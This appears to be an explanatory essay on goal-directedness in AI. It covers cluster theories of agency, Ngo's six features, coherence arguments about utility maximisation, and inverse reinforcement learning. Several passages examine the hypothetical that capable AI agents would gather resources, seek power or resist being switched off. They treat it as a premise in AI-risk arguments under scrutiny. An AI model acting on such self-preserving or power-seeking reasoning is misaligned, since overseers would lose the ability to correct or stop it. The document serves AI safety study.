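These ideas are older than Yudkowsky's essay. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. From the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed the theory that categories have typical members, or prototypes, and that other things belong to a category to a greater or lesser degree. The philosopher Richard Boyd added that some features occur together because common causes keep them together. Robins, for example, resemble one another because they share ancestors and interbreed.

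Not everyone accepts that natural categories are clusters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts this view with essentialism, which holds that each natural kind has a property that is necessary and sufficient for membership. Gold fits essentialism well, since an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, favours the cluster view but thinks Boyd's requirement of a causal mechanism is too strict. He argues that a cluster only needs to be stable to be useful for classification, whatever keeps it stable.

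A stable cluster is useful because someone who knows a few of a thing's features can predict others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts categories such as "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things". If we hear that something is a dog, we can expect it to have a heart, a good nose and an interest in food, but if we hear only that it is round and green, we can't predict its other features.

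Suppose an island has 100 species of animal, of which 50 have feathers, 50 can fly, and 45 have feathers and can fly. Learning that a species has feathers raises the probability that it can fly from 50 to 90 per cent, and reduces the uncertainty about whether it can fly from 1 bit to about 0.47. If feathers and flight were unrelated, about 25 species would have both, and learning that a species has feathers would not help predict whether it can fly.

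### Ngo's six features

Richard Ngo found neither the intentional stance nor the search definition adequate, and in 2020 he proposed describing goal-directedness by six abilities:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it decides between plans by the value of their outcomes.
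- *Scale*: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence*: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans when circumstances change, and does not just repeat a pattern.

Each ability comes in degrees, and Ngo calls the list a starting point, not a complete description. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, because it accounts for traffic when choosing a route. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to some extent. Even people don't fully have all of these abilities, since they have conflicting desires and often follow rules without regard to the outcome.

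A system can also be strong in some of these respects and weak in others. A question-answering program might know a great deal about the world but consider no plans at all, or only plans of one kind, such as solving a problem one part at a time.

The list is demanding because Ngo wanted to predict which AI systems might seek power as a means to their goals. A system would do this only if its goals were large enough for power to help, and if it acted on its reasoning even when the results were extreme. A much shorter list is enough to predict whether a room will stay warm.

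### The test cases side by side

The table uses one feature from each of the main accounts, including whether a system adapts. "Unlikely result" means the outcome would be improbable on a realistic baseline, and "goal predicts best" means no simple mechanical rule predicts the behaviour as well.

| System | Unlikely result | Recovers from disturbance | Goal predicts best | Searches against an objective | Adapts if its actions have new effects |
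|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Borderline | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Borderline | No | Slightly |
| Natural selection | Yes | Often | Borderline | Tries candidates, but has no objective | Yes |
| Mouse after cheese | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
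| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it receives the new rules |
| Language-model agent | Often | Often | Often | Unclear | Sometimes |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. The bacterium is borderline in the third column because "keep swimming while the sugar gets stronger, otherwise turn at random" is a short rule that predicts its movements fairly well. The entries for the language-model agent depend on the model and the task.

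The mouse and the chess program are typical goal-directed systems, and the thermostat is a less typical one. The features go together to some extent, since every system in the table that searches also recovers from disturbances. But these nine cases are a poor basis for estimating how closely the features go together in general, because philosophers and computer scientists picked most of them for having some of the features without the others. The features would go together much more closely in a random sample of animals.

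Suppose someone sees a thermostat keep a room at 20 degrees and asks whether it is goal-directed. On the cluster view, she should ask which of her expectations about a mouse or a person also hold for the thermostat. The thermostat will compensate for an open window, as a person who wanted a warm room would, but unlike a person it won't adapt if a cooling unit replaces the heater. If the boiler breaks down, a person might light a fire, whereas the thermostat will keep signalling to the broken boiler. Once she knows this, her predictions will be the same whether or not she calls the thermostat goal-directed.

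The chess program shows why this is better than a simple yes or no. An ordinary chess program has nearly every feature in the table, but it won't try to stop an opponent from switching the computer off, as a person who badly wanted to win might. This is because the only options it considers are moves on the board. In Ngo's terms, it is strong on planning and consequentialism but has no self-awareness and very little scale. We can use its position near the centre of one cluster to predict how it will play, but not what it would do to avoid being switched off.

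### Whether people are confused about agency

If agents form a cluster, the lack of an agreed definition may not be a problem. This bears on a dispute among researchers who study the mathematical foundations of agency, many of them influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. They often say "we are confused about agency", usually to argue for delaying AI development until the mathematics is better understood.

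Cole Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that the saying in the title of *We are confused about agency* (2026) is wrong. Statistics, economics, decision theory and computer science all study agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. Wyeth compares agency to life. Biologists know broad principles, such as evolution and thermodynamic limits, and also know that living things use a great variety of mechanisms. Agency may likewise be intricate without being confusing, though Wyeth grants that some specific puzzles remain, such as what it would take for an AI system to reliably allow people to correct it.

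In the discussion below the post, one participant asks for a definition of an agent and lists twenty cases to test it on. The reply describes agents as an "empirical cluster" of things that learn and plan to steer towards narrow targets. According to the reply, a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a steered rocket and the company Amazon are agents, natural selection is not, and a thermostat is a very weak agent or none at all. For the United Kingdom, the answer is only that thinking of it as an agent is sometimes useful. This is unlikely to be useful for a bacterium's membrane, because the membrane does several loosely connected jobs that make sense only as part of the whole cell.

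These last answers draw no boundary, and the cluster view doesn't require one. One critic objects that abandoning rigour loses a lot when the aim is to make AI safe. The reply is that only some approaches to safety need a precise definition of an agent. Another critic wants more than a list of typical features can provide, namely the ability to predict a system's behaviour as a nuclear engineer does, who can calculate a power station's output and radiation in advance and prepare for the ways it might fail.

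Other critics think a better theory can be found. The standard theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, works best for ideal agents with no limits on computation, and one critic thinks its anomalies are clues to a replacement. Physicists before Einstein also made accurate predictions using concepts of space and time that later needed revision. A defender of the post sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited computation. A critic answers that any such theory should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. This requirement is sensible, but, as the next commenter points out, it doesn't show that a theory meeting it exists.

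The history of biology, which both sides cite, suggests that they could both be right. Carl Linnaeus classified plants and animals by their shared features more than a century before Darwin published his theory. Many of his groups were real clusters that people could use to make good predictions. But he couldn't explain why species fall into groups within larger groups. The explanation is common descent, which is now a central idea in biology. Similarly, we may be able to recognise agents without knowing why their features go together.

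A theory of goal-directedness might not make its boundary any sharper, however. Chemistry could define gold sharply because gold's colour, density and resistance to rust all depend on the structure of one kind of atom. Evolution and genetics explain a great deal about living things, but biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. Goal-directedness seems more like life than like gold, since a mouse that remembers where the cheese is and one that follows its smell can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. A proof that everything that behaves like an agent has the same internal structure would be a reason to reconsider this comparison.

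### Which features to count

The table has no column for whether a system keeps itself alive. Barandiaran and Rama would presumably add one, and Bedau would add one for whether the outcome benefits the system. Either column would move the bacterium closer to the mouse and further from the thermostat. If we instead removed the table's last column, the thermostat and the bacterium would have identical rows. So the disagreement about which feature is essential becomes a disagreement about which features to include and how much weight to give them.

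Including every possible feature does not help. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every logically possible way of grouping things counts equally, any two different things are exactly as similar as any other two. Suppose we describe things only by whether they have feathers and whether they fly. There are then four types of thing, and $2^4 = 16$ possible groups of these types, including the group of all four and the empty group. A robin (feathers, flies) and a penguin (feathers, doesn't fly) are both in four of these groups, since each of the other two types can be in or out. But a robin and a stone (neither) are also both in four. We can say that the robin is more like the penguin only if we count "has feathers" as more important than an artificial group such as "has feathers and flies, or has neither feathers nor flight".

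In response to such worries, Zack Davis argues in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that the facts still limit where it makes sense to draw a boundary. We choose what we want to predict, and the facts then determine which things are alike in the relevant respects. Someone designing a fast submarine can reasonably group dolphins with tuna, and someone studying how animals feed their young will group them with cows, but dolphins breathe air under either grouping.

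The same issue comes up in the discussion of Wyeth's post, where one participant says that observers create the separation between an agent and its surroundings when they model the world. Another replies that a chair and the floor under it are physically separate, because the bonds within the chair are far stronger than those between the chair and the floor. Similarly, when two people talk, much more information flows within each brain than between them. The first participant answers that even this comparison relies on a model. That is true, but a model that includes the bond strengths will also include the difference between them, whoever builds it.

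We can also choose the columns of the table according to what we want to predict. A feature belongs in the table if it helps to predict other features that matter for that purpose. Self-maintenance does this to some extent, since things that keep themselves alive generally recover from disturbances. But thermostats and chess programs recover from disturbances without maintaining themselves, which is a reason to include self-maintenance as one feature among several and not to make it a requirement.

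### Drawing a line for laws and tests

A regulator has to do more than say that some systems are more typical agents than others, because a company needs to know whether a law on goal-directed AI systems applies to the product it is about to sell. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and controlling the agency of these systems directly, along several dimensions and separately from their intelligence.

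A rule can set a precise threshold even when the cluster it applies to has no precise boundary. Many countries limit drivers' blood alcohol, although nobody thinks that people become drunk at exactly the legal limit. The limit is useful because police can measure blood alcohol and because drivers above the limit have more accidents. Legislators chose the number and can change it without discovering anything new about what drunkenness is.

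It is harder to choose a rule for regulating systems when the rule depends on several features. Suppose a regulator gives each system up to 10 points for each of Ngo's six abilities and regulates those with a total above 35. A chess program might get 10 for planning, consequentialism, coherence and flexibility and nothing for the other two, a total of 40. An office assistant with access to its employer's bank account might get 5 for everything, a total of 30. The law would apply to the chess program and not to the assistant, which could do far more damage. If the regulator instead required at least 4 points for every ability, the law would cover the assistant and not the chess program, but it would exempt any system that lacked just one ability. A computer worm, for example, makes no plans but can still shut down a hospital. It seems better to set a separate limit for each feature, based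 on the harm the feature makes more likely.

Drawing on anthropology and sociology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency depends on the social setting as well as the individual system. This matters to a regulator even if they don't accept the whole view. The same language model may only answer questions in one product and make payments in another, so testing the model alone cannot determine which rules should apply to both.

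### When the features come apart

The strongest reason to doubt the cluster view as a guide to AI is that the features may go together only in animals. Natural selection favoured animals that could reach food and safety in a changing world. Planning, persistence and flexibility all help with that, and an animal that could plan but never acted on its plans would have left few descendants. Selection is therefore a common cause of the kind Boyd had in mind. Engineers, however, can build systems with any one of these features and not the others.

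Suppose that someone releases 300 mechanical toys on the island with 100 species of animal. The factory decided separately whether each toy should have feathers and whether it should fly, and made 75 of each combination. There are now 200 feathered things on the island, of which 45 animals and 75 toys can fly. The probability that a feathered thing can fly has therefore fallen from 90 to 60 per cent. Knowing whether something has feathers now reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether it can fly by about 0.03 bits, instead of 0.53. If she can tell toys from animals, she can still use the old rule for the animals alone.

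*Decomposing Agency* (2024) makes a similar point about AI. Humans are the central example of agents, so people naturally start from a very clever human when they imagine an advanced AI system. They may then carry over assumptions that are true of humans but need not be true of future systems, such as the assumption that an agent is a single, indivisible thing. One component might contain an important part of agency without being an agent. For example, one program could write plans, a second could choose between them and a third could carry them out. Conversely, Ngo observes that a group of systems might have his six features even if no member has them all, as long as the members work together well enough.

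Ngo also argues that intelligence alone does not make a system agentic, and that training has to favour agency. The human visual system does very sophisticated processing without being particularly goal-directed. Skills that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa, so a machine that does scientific research might be easier to build than one with desires like ours.

But he gives reasons to expect the features to cluster again. A system trained in a complicated world, especially one with competitors, will do better if it plans far ahead and changes its plans when they fail. Companies also have a reason to build such systems, because an assistant that can work out how to complete a task is more useful than one that needs instructions for every step. Language-model agents are an early product of this demand. If training and the market favour the same combination of features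 that natural selection did, the cluster could form again in machines.

Whether that is happening is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of system. Until this is settled, an AI system's excellent plan doesn't show that the system will persist after a setback, still pursue the same outcome next week, or object to being switched off, and each of these needs to be tested separately.

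## Whether every system maximises some utility function

A claim about a system's goal is informative only if some behaviour would have made it false. But whatever a system does, a simple construction gives a utility function that its behaviour maximises, which seems to show that no behaviour would make such a claim false.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and writes down the results, and a robot then twitches left for each head and right for each tail. There are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible sequences of 100 twitches. Let $h^*$ be the sequence that the robot produced, and let

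$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot scores 1, the maximum. If the coin had landed differently, we would have replaced $h^*$ with another sequence, and the robot would still have scored 1.

Robin Hanson raised this worry in 2008, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Optimization*. He thought it arose whenever we lack a narrow enough idea of which preferences are likely, but said it causes little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky suggested that this is because most things we call optimisers keep their preferences for longer than we spend observing them, and those of the same kind, such as people, often want similar things.

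Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a version that covers everything a system would do, not just what it did. The utility at each step is 1 if the system takes the action its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then earns 1, the maximum, at every step.

This version needs a small change if a system can be destroyed. Suppose that a left twitch at step 40, which the list prescribes, would tip the robot off its table and break it. Obeying the list earns 40 points in all, but twitching right at step 40 and then obeying again earns 99. To make the robot a perfect maximiser, we have to withhold all points after the first departure from the list.

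### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires

Shah was responding to an argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. Its first premise is that a very capable agent will not make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The second is that an agent that avoids all such choices behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The reasoning behind this second premise is known as coherence arguments. The third premise is that such maximisers tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

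That step leans heavily on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between *lotteries*, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, such as a 20 per cent chance of cheese. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states it with four axioms. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all of them:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
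- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The utilities are derived from the preferences. Suppose a mouse likes cheese, and we assign a utility of 0 to getting no cheese and 10 to getting the whole cheese. If the axioms hold, there is some chance of getting the whole cheese, and otherwise none, that the mouse likes exactly as much as getting a certain crumb. If that chance is 20 per cent, the crumb has a utility of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. The theorem therefore shows that a few numbers can summarise the mouse's preferences if they satisfy the axioms,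 not that the mouse should maximise anything. It also places no limit on what the mouse wants, and a mouse that preferred having no cheese to having cheese could satisfy all four axioms.

### Going round in circles

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to exchange any drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea. A trader sells her cocoa for the tea and a penny, then coffee for the cocoa and a penny, then tea for the coffee and a penny. She has her tea back and is 3 pence poorer. After 100 rounds she is £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function over drinks fits her choices, because tea would have to be worth more than coffee, coffee more than cocoa, and cocoa more than tea.

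She has lost out only if all she cares about is which drink she ends up with and how much money she has left. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out that an airline could equally claim to have money-pumped its passengers. Someone who flies to Rome and back ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

We can make the tea drinker consistent by splitting "tea" into "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was cocoa", and doing the same for coffee and cocoa. Her three choices then involve six different outcomes, each appearing once, so her preferences can't run in a circle. A utility function that gives 1 to the three outcomes she accepted and 0 to the three she refused fits her choices. The theorem therefore constrains her choices only after someone has decided when two outcomes count as the same.

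Complete histories are the most fine-grained outcomes possible. Shah points out that if the world involves no chance, the axioms require little more than a ranking without cycles. A system goes through only one history, so we can always rank that history highest.

An agent may also move in a circle as part of a plan. *A confusion about preference orderings* criticises the assumption that an agent that prefers one state to another will only move towards the preferred one. For example, a mouse may leave a crumb and cross an empty corridor, which it likes less, to reach a whole cheese, which it likes best.

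Yudkowsky's example of a real circle comes from evolutionary biology. Gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A, so a population in which C is common will fill with B, then A, then C again. Because no variant ranks above the others, Yudkowsky does not count this as optimisation unless the states along the way are valuable in themselves.

A reader objected that repeated switching can be sensible. A prisoner offered food, water or a good book every few hours will not choose the same thing each time, because a meal is worth less to someone who has just eaten. That is true, but we can get independent evidence about which outcomes matter to the prisoner, for example by withholding his dinner and seeing whether he chooses food again. For the population, we could assign a high utility to the whole cycle, but our only reason would be that the cycle occurred. Yudkowsky's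 verdict therefore seems right, as long as outcomes are defined by which variant is common.

### Intelligence without a goal

Shah uses the construction to argue that a system can maximise a utility function without having a goal. He considers a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each maximises some utility function, yet none of them seems to pursue a goal. Nobody can exploit them either, because it is hard to find anything they want and could lose.

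Such agents need not be stupid. A twitching robot could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and can work out how to bring about various outcomes, without that part being connected to its motors. Shah agrees that nobody would build this, but he argues that predicting goal-directed AI then depends on what people are likely to build, and not just on mathematics. He leaves open whether people will build goal-directed AI.

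The same gap affects the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. If a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight mistake might only mean giving 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The worry is reasonable for mistakes about something broad, such as what makes a human life go well, but a utility function built from such concepts already describes a goal.

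Shah's argument is valid, and his critics mostly accept it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls it technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Any such connection must come from a restriction on which utility functions count.

### Restricting the utility function

One way to restrict the utility function is to define it over states of the world rather than over actions or whole histories. The robot's arm returns to the same position many times, sometimes moving left from it and sometimes right, and no preference between arm positions explains both movements. MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, similarly leaves a system's own actions out of the target.

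This restriction rules out some real goals. A person may want to keep a promise or walk over a mountain, and neither goal depends only on how things end up. Adding up the value of each moment works for the goal of keeping a room warm, but not for ringing a bell exactly once, because a reward for each ring makes two rings better than one. Many reinforcement learning researchers assume that such sums can express everything we mean by a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for this assumption to hold, rather than accept or reject it outright.

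We could record in the state whether the bell has rung. But if states can contain records, the triviality can return. Suppose each twitch leaves a scratch on the table. A detailed enough description of the table after 100 twitches then identifies the whole sequence, and we can give that state a utility of 1. To avoid this, someone still has to choose a description of the state that leaves out enough detail.

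Another restriction is to penalise complexity, as the message-length test does. Listing the robot's 100 twitches takes 100 bits. Describing them with the utility function $U$ takes a few bits more, because $U$ has to specify $h^*$, which takes 100 bits, and what to do with it. The agent that always chooses the "A" action has a short utility function, but a rule without preferences is shorter still, as it was for the device that always moves left.

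Shah also relies on simplicity when he discusses mechanisms. He would usually expect goal-directed behaviour from a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises its expected value, because a function that fits inside the system must be fairly simple. But penalising complexity counts against complicated goals as well as invented ones. Stating what a government wants might take millions of bits, and a short record of its decisions would not be enough evidence to justify such a long description.

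The remaining option is to require that the utility function predict behaviour in situations we did not use to find it. The robot's $U$ fails this test because it covers only the first 100 twitches, so it gives every continuation the same utility. Its chance of predicting the next 20 twitches is one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million, the same as guessing at random.

Shah's version avoids this, since it covers every history the robot might encounter. But we could write it down only if we already knew what the robot does in each of them, so we learn nothing new from it. The restriction takes more effort to apply than the others, because someone has to create new situations or wait for them. We also have to assume that the goal stays the same in the meantime, which was Yudkowsky's point about stable preferences.

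### Whether coherence pulls towards goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's conclusion is too strong. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, even though an observer can always invent preferences that fit its behaviour. If its behaviour serves its actual preferences badly, pressure to become coherent will change what it does.

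Suppose a program is designed to deliver parcels and save fuel. It will use up to 1 litre on an extra parcel in the morning and up to 3 in the afternoon, so it refuses a morning parcel that would take 1.5 litres and accepts an afternoon parcel that takes 2.5. If it accepted the morning parcel and refused the afternoon one, it would deliver just as many parcels with a litre less fuel. If the program detects this, it can do better by using the same limit all day, and anyone who knows that limit can then predict which parcels it will take.

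This is a good reason to expect a system with half-formed goals to pursue them more consistently as it improves. But the twitching robot isn't losing anything it wants, so the argument doesn't suggest that it will acquire a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. The pull that Grace describes can only strengthen a system's existing preferences about outcomes.

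Training can make a program pursue results. Developers often reward a program for its results, and a program that runs in circles usually gets worse results than one that doesn't. Training will therefore tend to remove the circles, even though we could invent a utility function that values them. This may be the best answer to the example of the twitching robot, because rewarding results is unlikely to produce one. But the answer depends on what developers choose to reward, which is the kind of extra fact that Shah said the argument needed.

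### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to an earlier step. Writers on AI often claim that theorems show an agent is liable to choose *dominated* strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found none that establishes the claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does link avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

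Thornley doubts the assumption of completeness. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make her prefer that pile. If she still prefers neither after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

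She may still be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She exchanges them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has to it. She then exchanges the album for the egg alone, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either, and ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

But she doesn't have to make the second exchange. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, since she gave up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

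The rule never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would make her act against her preferences if it ruled out Y, because she likes Y less than X, and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. But then she would like both less than X, and having foreseen this, she would have kept X.

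In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms. Thornley notes that the arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness, so those arguments fail if completeness does.

In the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader called the title wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness. Others use "coherence theorem" more broadly, for any result that derives some kind of consistency from avoiding some kind of loss, and several theorems fit that definition. That part of the dispute is about a word. Under either definition, the example of the egg and the album shows that an agent can avoid this kind of loss without having complete preferences.

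Thornley holds that no utility function can represent such an agent, while Shah holds that one exists for any behaviour. Thornley's claim concerns the agent's preferences, whereas Shah's concerns only what it does. No utility function over the egg, the album and the dollar can represent the gap in the woman's preferences. Her actual choices, including her refusal of the bare egg, maximise many utility functions over histories. They also fit an ordinary ranking with the album first, then the egg with the dollar, then the egg alone. An observer would need to see her make other choices to discover the gap.

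### Two doors and two rooms

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, use a setting in which utility functions do restrict behaviour. Time runs in steps, each action has one certain result, and only the state at the final step has value. The value of an earlier state is then the best value that the system can reach from it:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s').$$

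Suppose a mouse can enter a box by the front or side door, and can go from either to a room with cheese or a room with nuts. It goes to the cheese when it enters by the front door and to the nuts when it enters by the side door. If it is maximising utility, the first choice implies that the cheese is worth at least as much as the nuts, and the second implies the reverse. Both can be true only if the two rooms are worth exactly the same, in which case any behaviour would have been optimal. So no utility function that values one room above the other is consistent with the mouse's behaviour.

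If a mouse tossed a coin at each of ten doors to pick a room, it would have only a $2/2^{10}$, or one in 512, chance of making the same choice every time. If a mouse chooses the cheese from all ten doors, it has passed a test that it could easily have failed.

Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the result depends on how outcomes are described. If reaching the cheese room by the front door and reaching it by the side door count as different final states, the inconsistent mouse becomes a perfect maximiser. The same happens whenever each final state can be reached by only one route, as on the scratched table.

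A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that the theorem assumes values over outcomes, when a coherence theorem should derive them from preferences. The objection is fair if the aim is to show that every capable agent must have such values. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether a particular mouse has them, since she can treat the rooms as outcomes and look for values that fit the mouse's behaviour.

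### When the claim has content

"It has a utility function" can therefore mean several things, and they differ in what would count against them.

| Claim about a system | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Some utility function over complete histories ranks its behaviour highest | Nothing |
| Some utility function over stated outcomes, which does not value them all equally, fits its choices | Choosing cheese from one door and nuts from the other |
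| A short utility function describes its behaviour better than any equally simple rule without a goal | A rule such as "always twitch left" |
| A utility function that we named beforehand predicts what it will do | Failure in new situations, beyond what its known limits explain |
| It calculates with a utility function that it represents internally | Finding no such calculation inside it |

The claim in the first row is true of everything, so it can't show that an AI system will resist being switched off. Showing that requires defending a stronger claim. The claim in the fourth row is the most useful for prediction, and it doesn't require the system to satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese but wavers between two kinds of nut has incomplete preferences, yet we can still predict that it will go to the cheese when there is some.

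## Whether behaviour reveals which goal a system has

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested using the method to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the method is used to find which goal a system pursues, whereas their own measure is of how far it pursues a goal.

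Ng and Russell assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, but many rewards still fit it. Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction and finds cheese there. A reward of 10 for cheese or a reward of 10 for being on the left would explain the turn. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that a reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward that most favours the observed policy over worse ones. This eliminates the zero reward, which gives turning left no advantage over turning right. But it doesn't distinguish the reward for cheese from the reward for being on the left, since both favour the left turn equally.

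### When nobody knows how the system plans

People often make poor choices, so their behaviour may not be optimal for what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer if she doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe the agent by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. They assume the observer knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

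Suppose Alice plays a simple form of poker. She can fold, which neither wins nor loses a chip, or call, which wins a chip if her hand is strong and loses one if it is weak. She always calls with a strong hand and folds with a weak one. Her play fits at least three different pairings of a goal with a way of acting on it.

| Planner | Reward | Strong hand | Weak hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | +1 for winning a chip, −1 for losing one | Calls | Folds |
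| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for winning a chip, +1 for losing one | Calls | Folds |
| Calls with strong hands and folds with weak ones, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Calls | Folds |

In the middle row, Alice wants to lose chips but always does what serves that aim worst. One can reverse any pair in this way. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

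$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

In the bottom row, Alice plays from habit. The habit ignores rewards, so we could replace the zeros with any other numbers. Her behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward. The triviality construction gives another pair, in which she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does.

Watching Alice play more hands would not help, because the pairs all predict the same play in every hand. This matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, it will do at least half as badly as the worst case under some possible reward.

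One might hope to choose the simplest pair, as the message-length test chooses the shortest description. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a few extra bits, $c$, so every pair that fits satisfies

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy. The habit pair consists of the policy and a reward of zero, so it is hardly longer than the policy and must be within a few bits of the shortest pair. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity also fails to distinguish wanting chips from wanting to lose them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a programming language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, but argue that no reasonable language would do this.

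"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) conjectures that the sensible pair of planner and reward probably takes longer to describe than the other pairs that fit the same behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. These people's policy includes only what they would pay, but a sensible planner and reward would also have to specify how far each price was a mistake. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may answer differently if the questions come in another order.

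An observer who only wants to predict Alice's play can use any of the pairs, since they all give the same predictions. For some machines, the reversed pair may be just a different notation, because a program that picks the plan with the lowest cost also picks the one with the highest value if we define value as minus cost. The choice of pair matters if the observer wants to help Alice, or to know how Alice would play if she reasoned better. If Alice wants to lose chips, better reasoning would lead her to fold her strong hands and call with her weak ones.

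### Assumptions that break the tie

We can make the modest assumption that Alice does better than chance at getting what she wants. This rules out the reversed pair and the habit pair, whose reward is zero. It doesn't rule out a reward for whatever she does, so we also have to require that the reward depend on results, such as getting chips.

Many methods rest on the stronger assumption that people are *noisily rational*: the more valuable an action is, the more likely they are to choose it, by the same exponential formula as in MEG. The assumption works reasonably well for random mistakes. But if someone repeatedly makes the same bad bargain, a researcher using such a method will conclude that she likes it. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences.

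Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as rational and can't be learned by observing the policy. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One could try to derive them from evolution, by treating a bias as an efficient use of limited thinking in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

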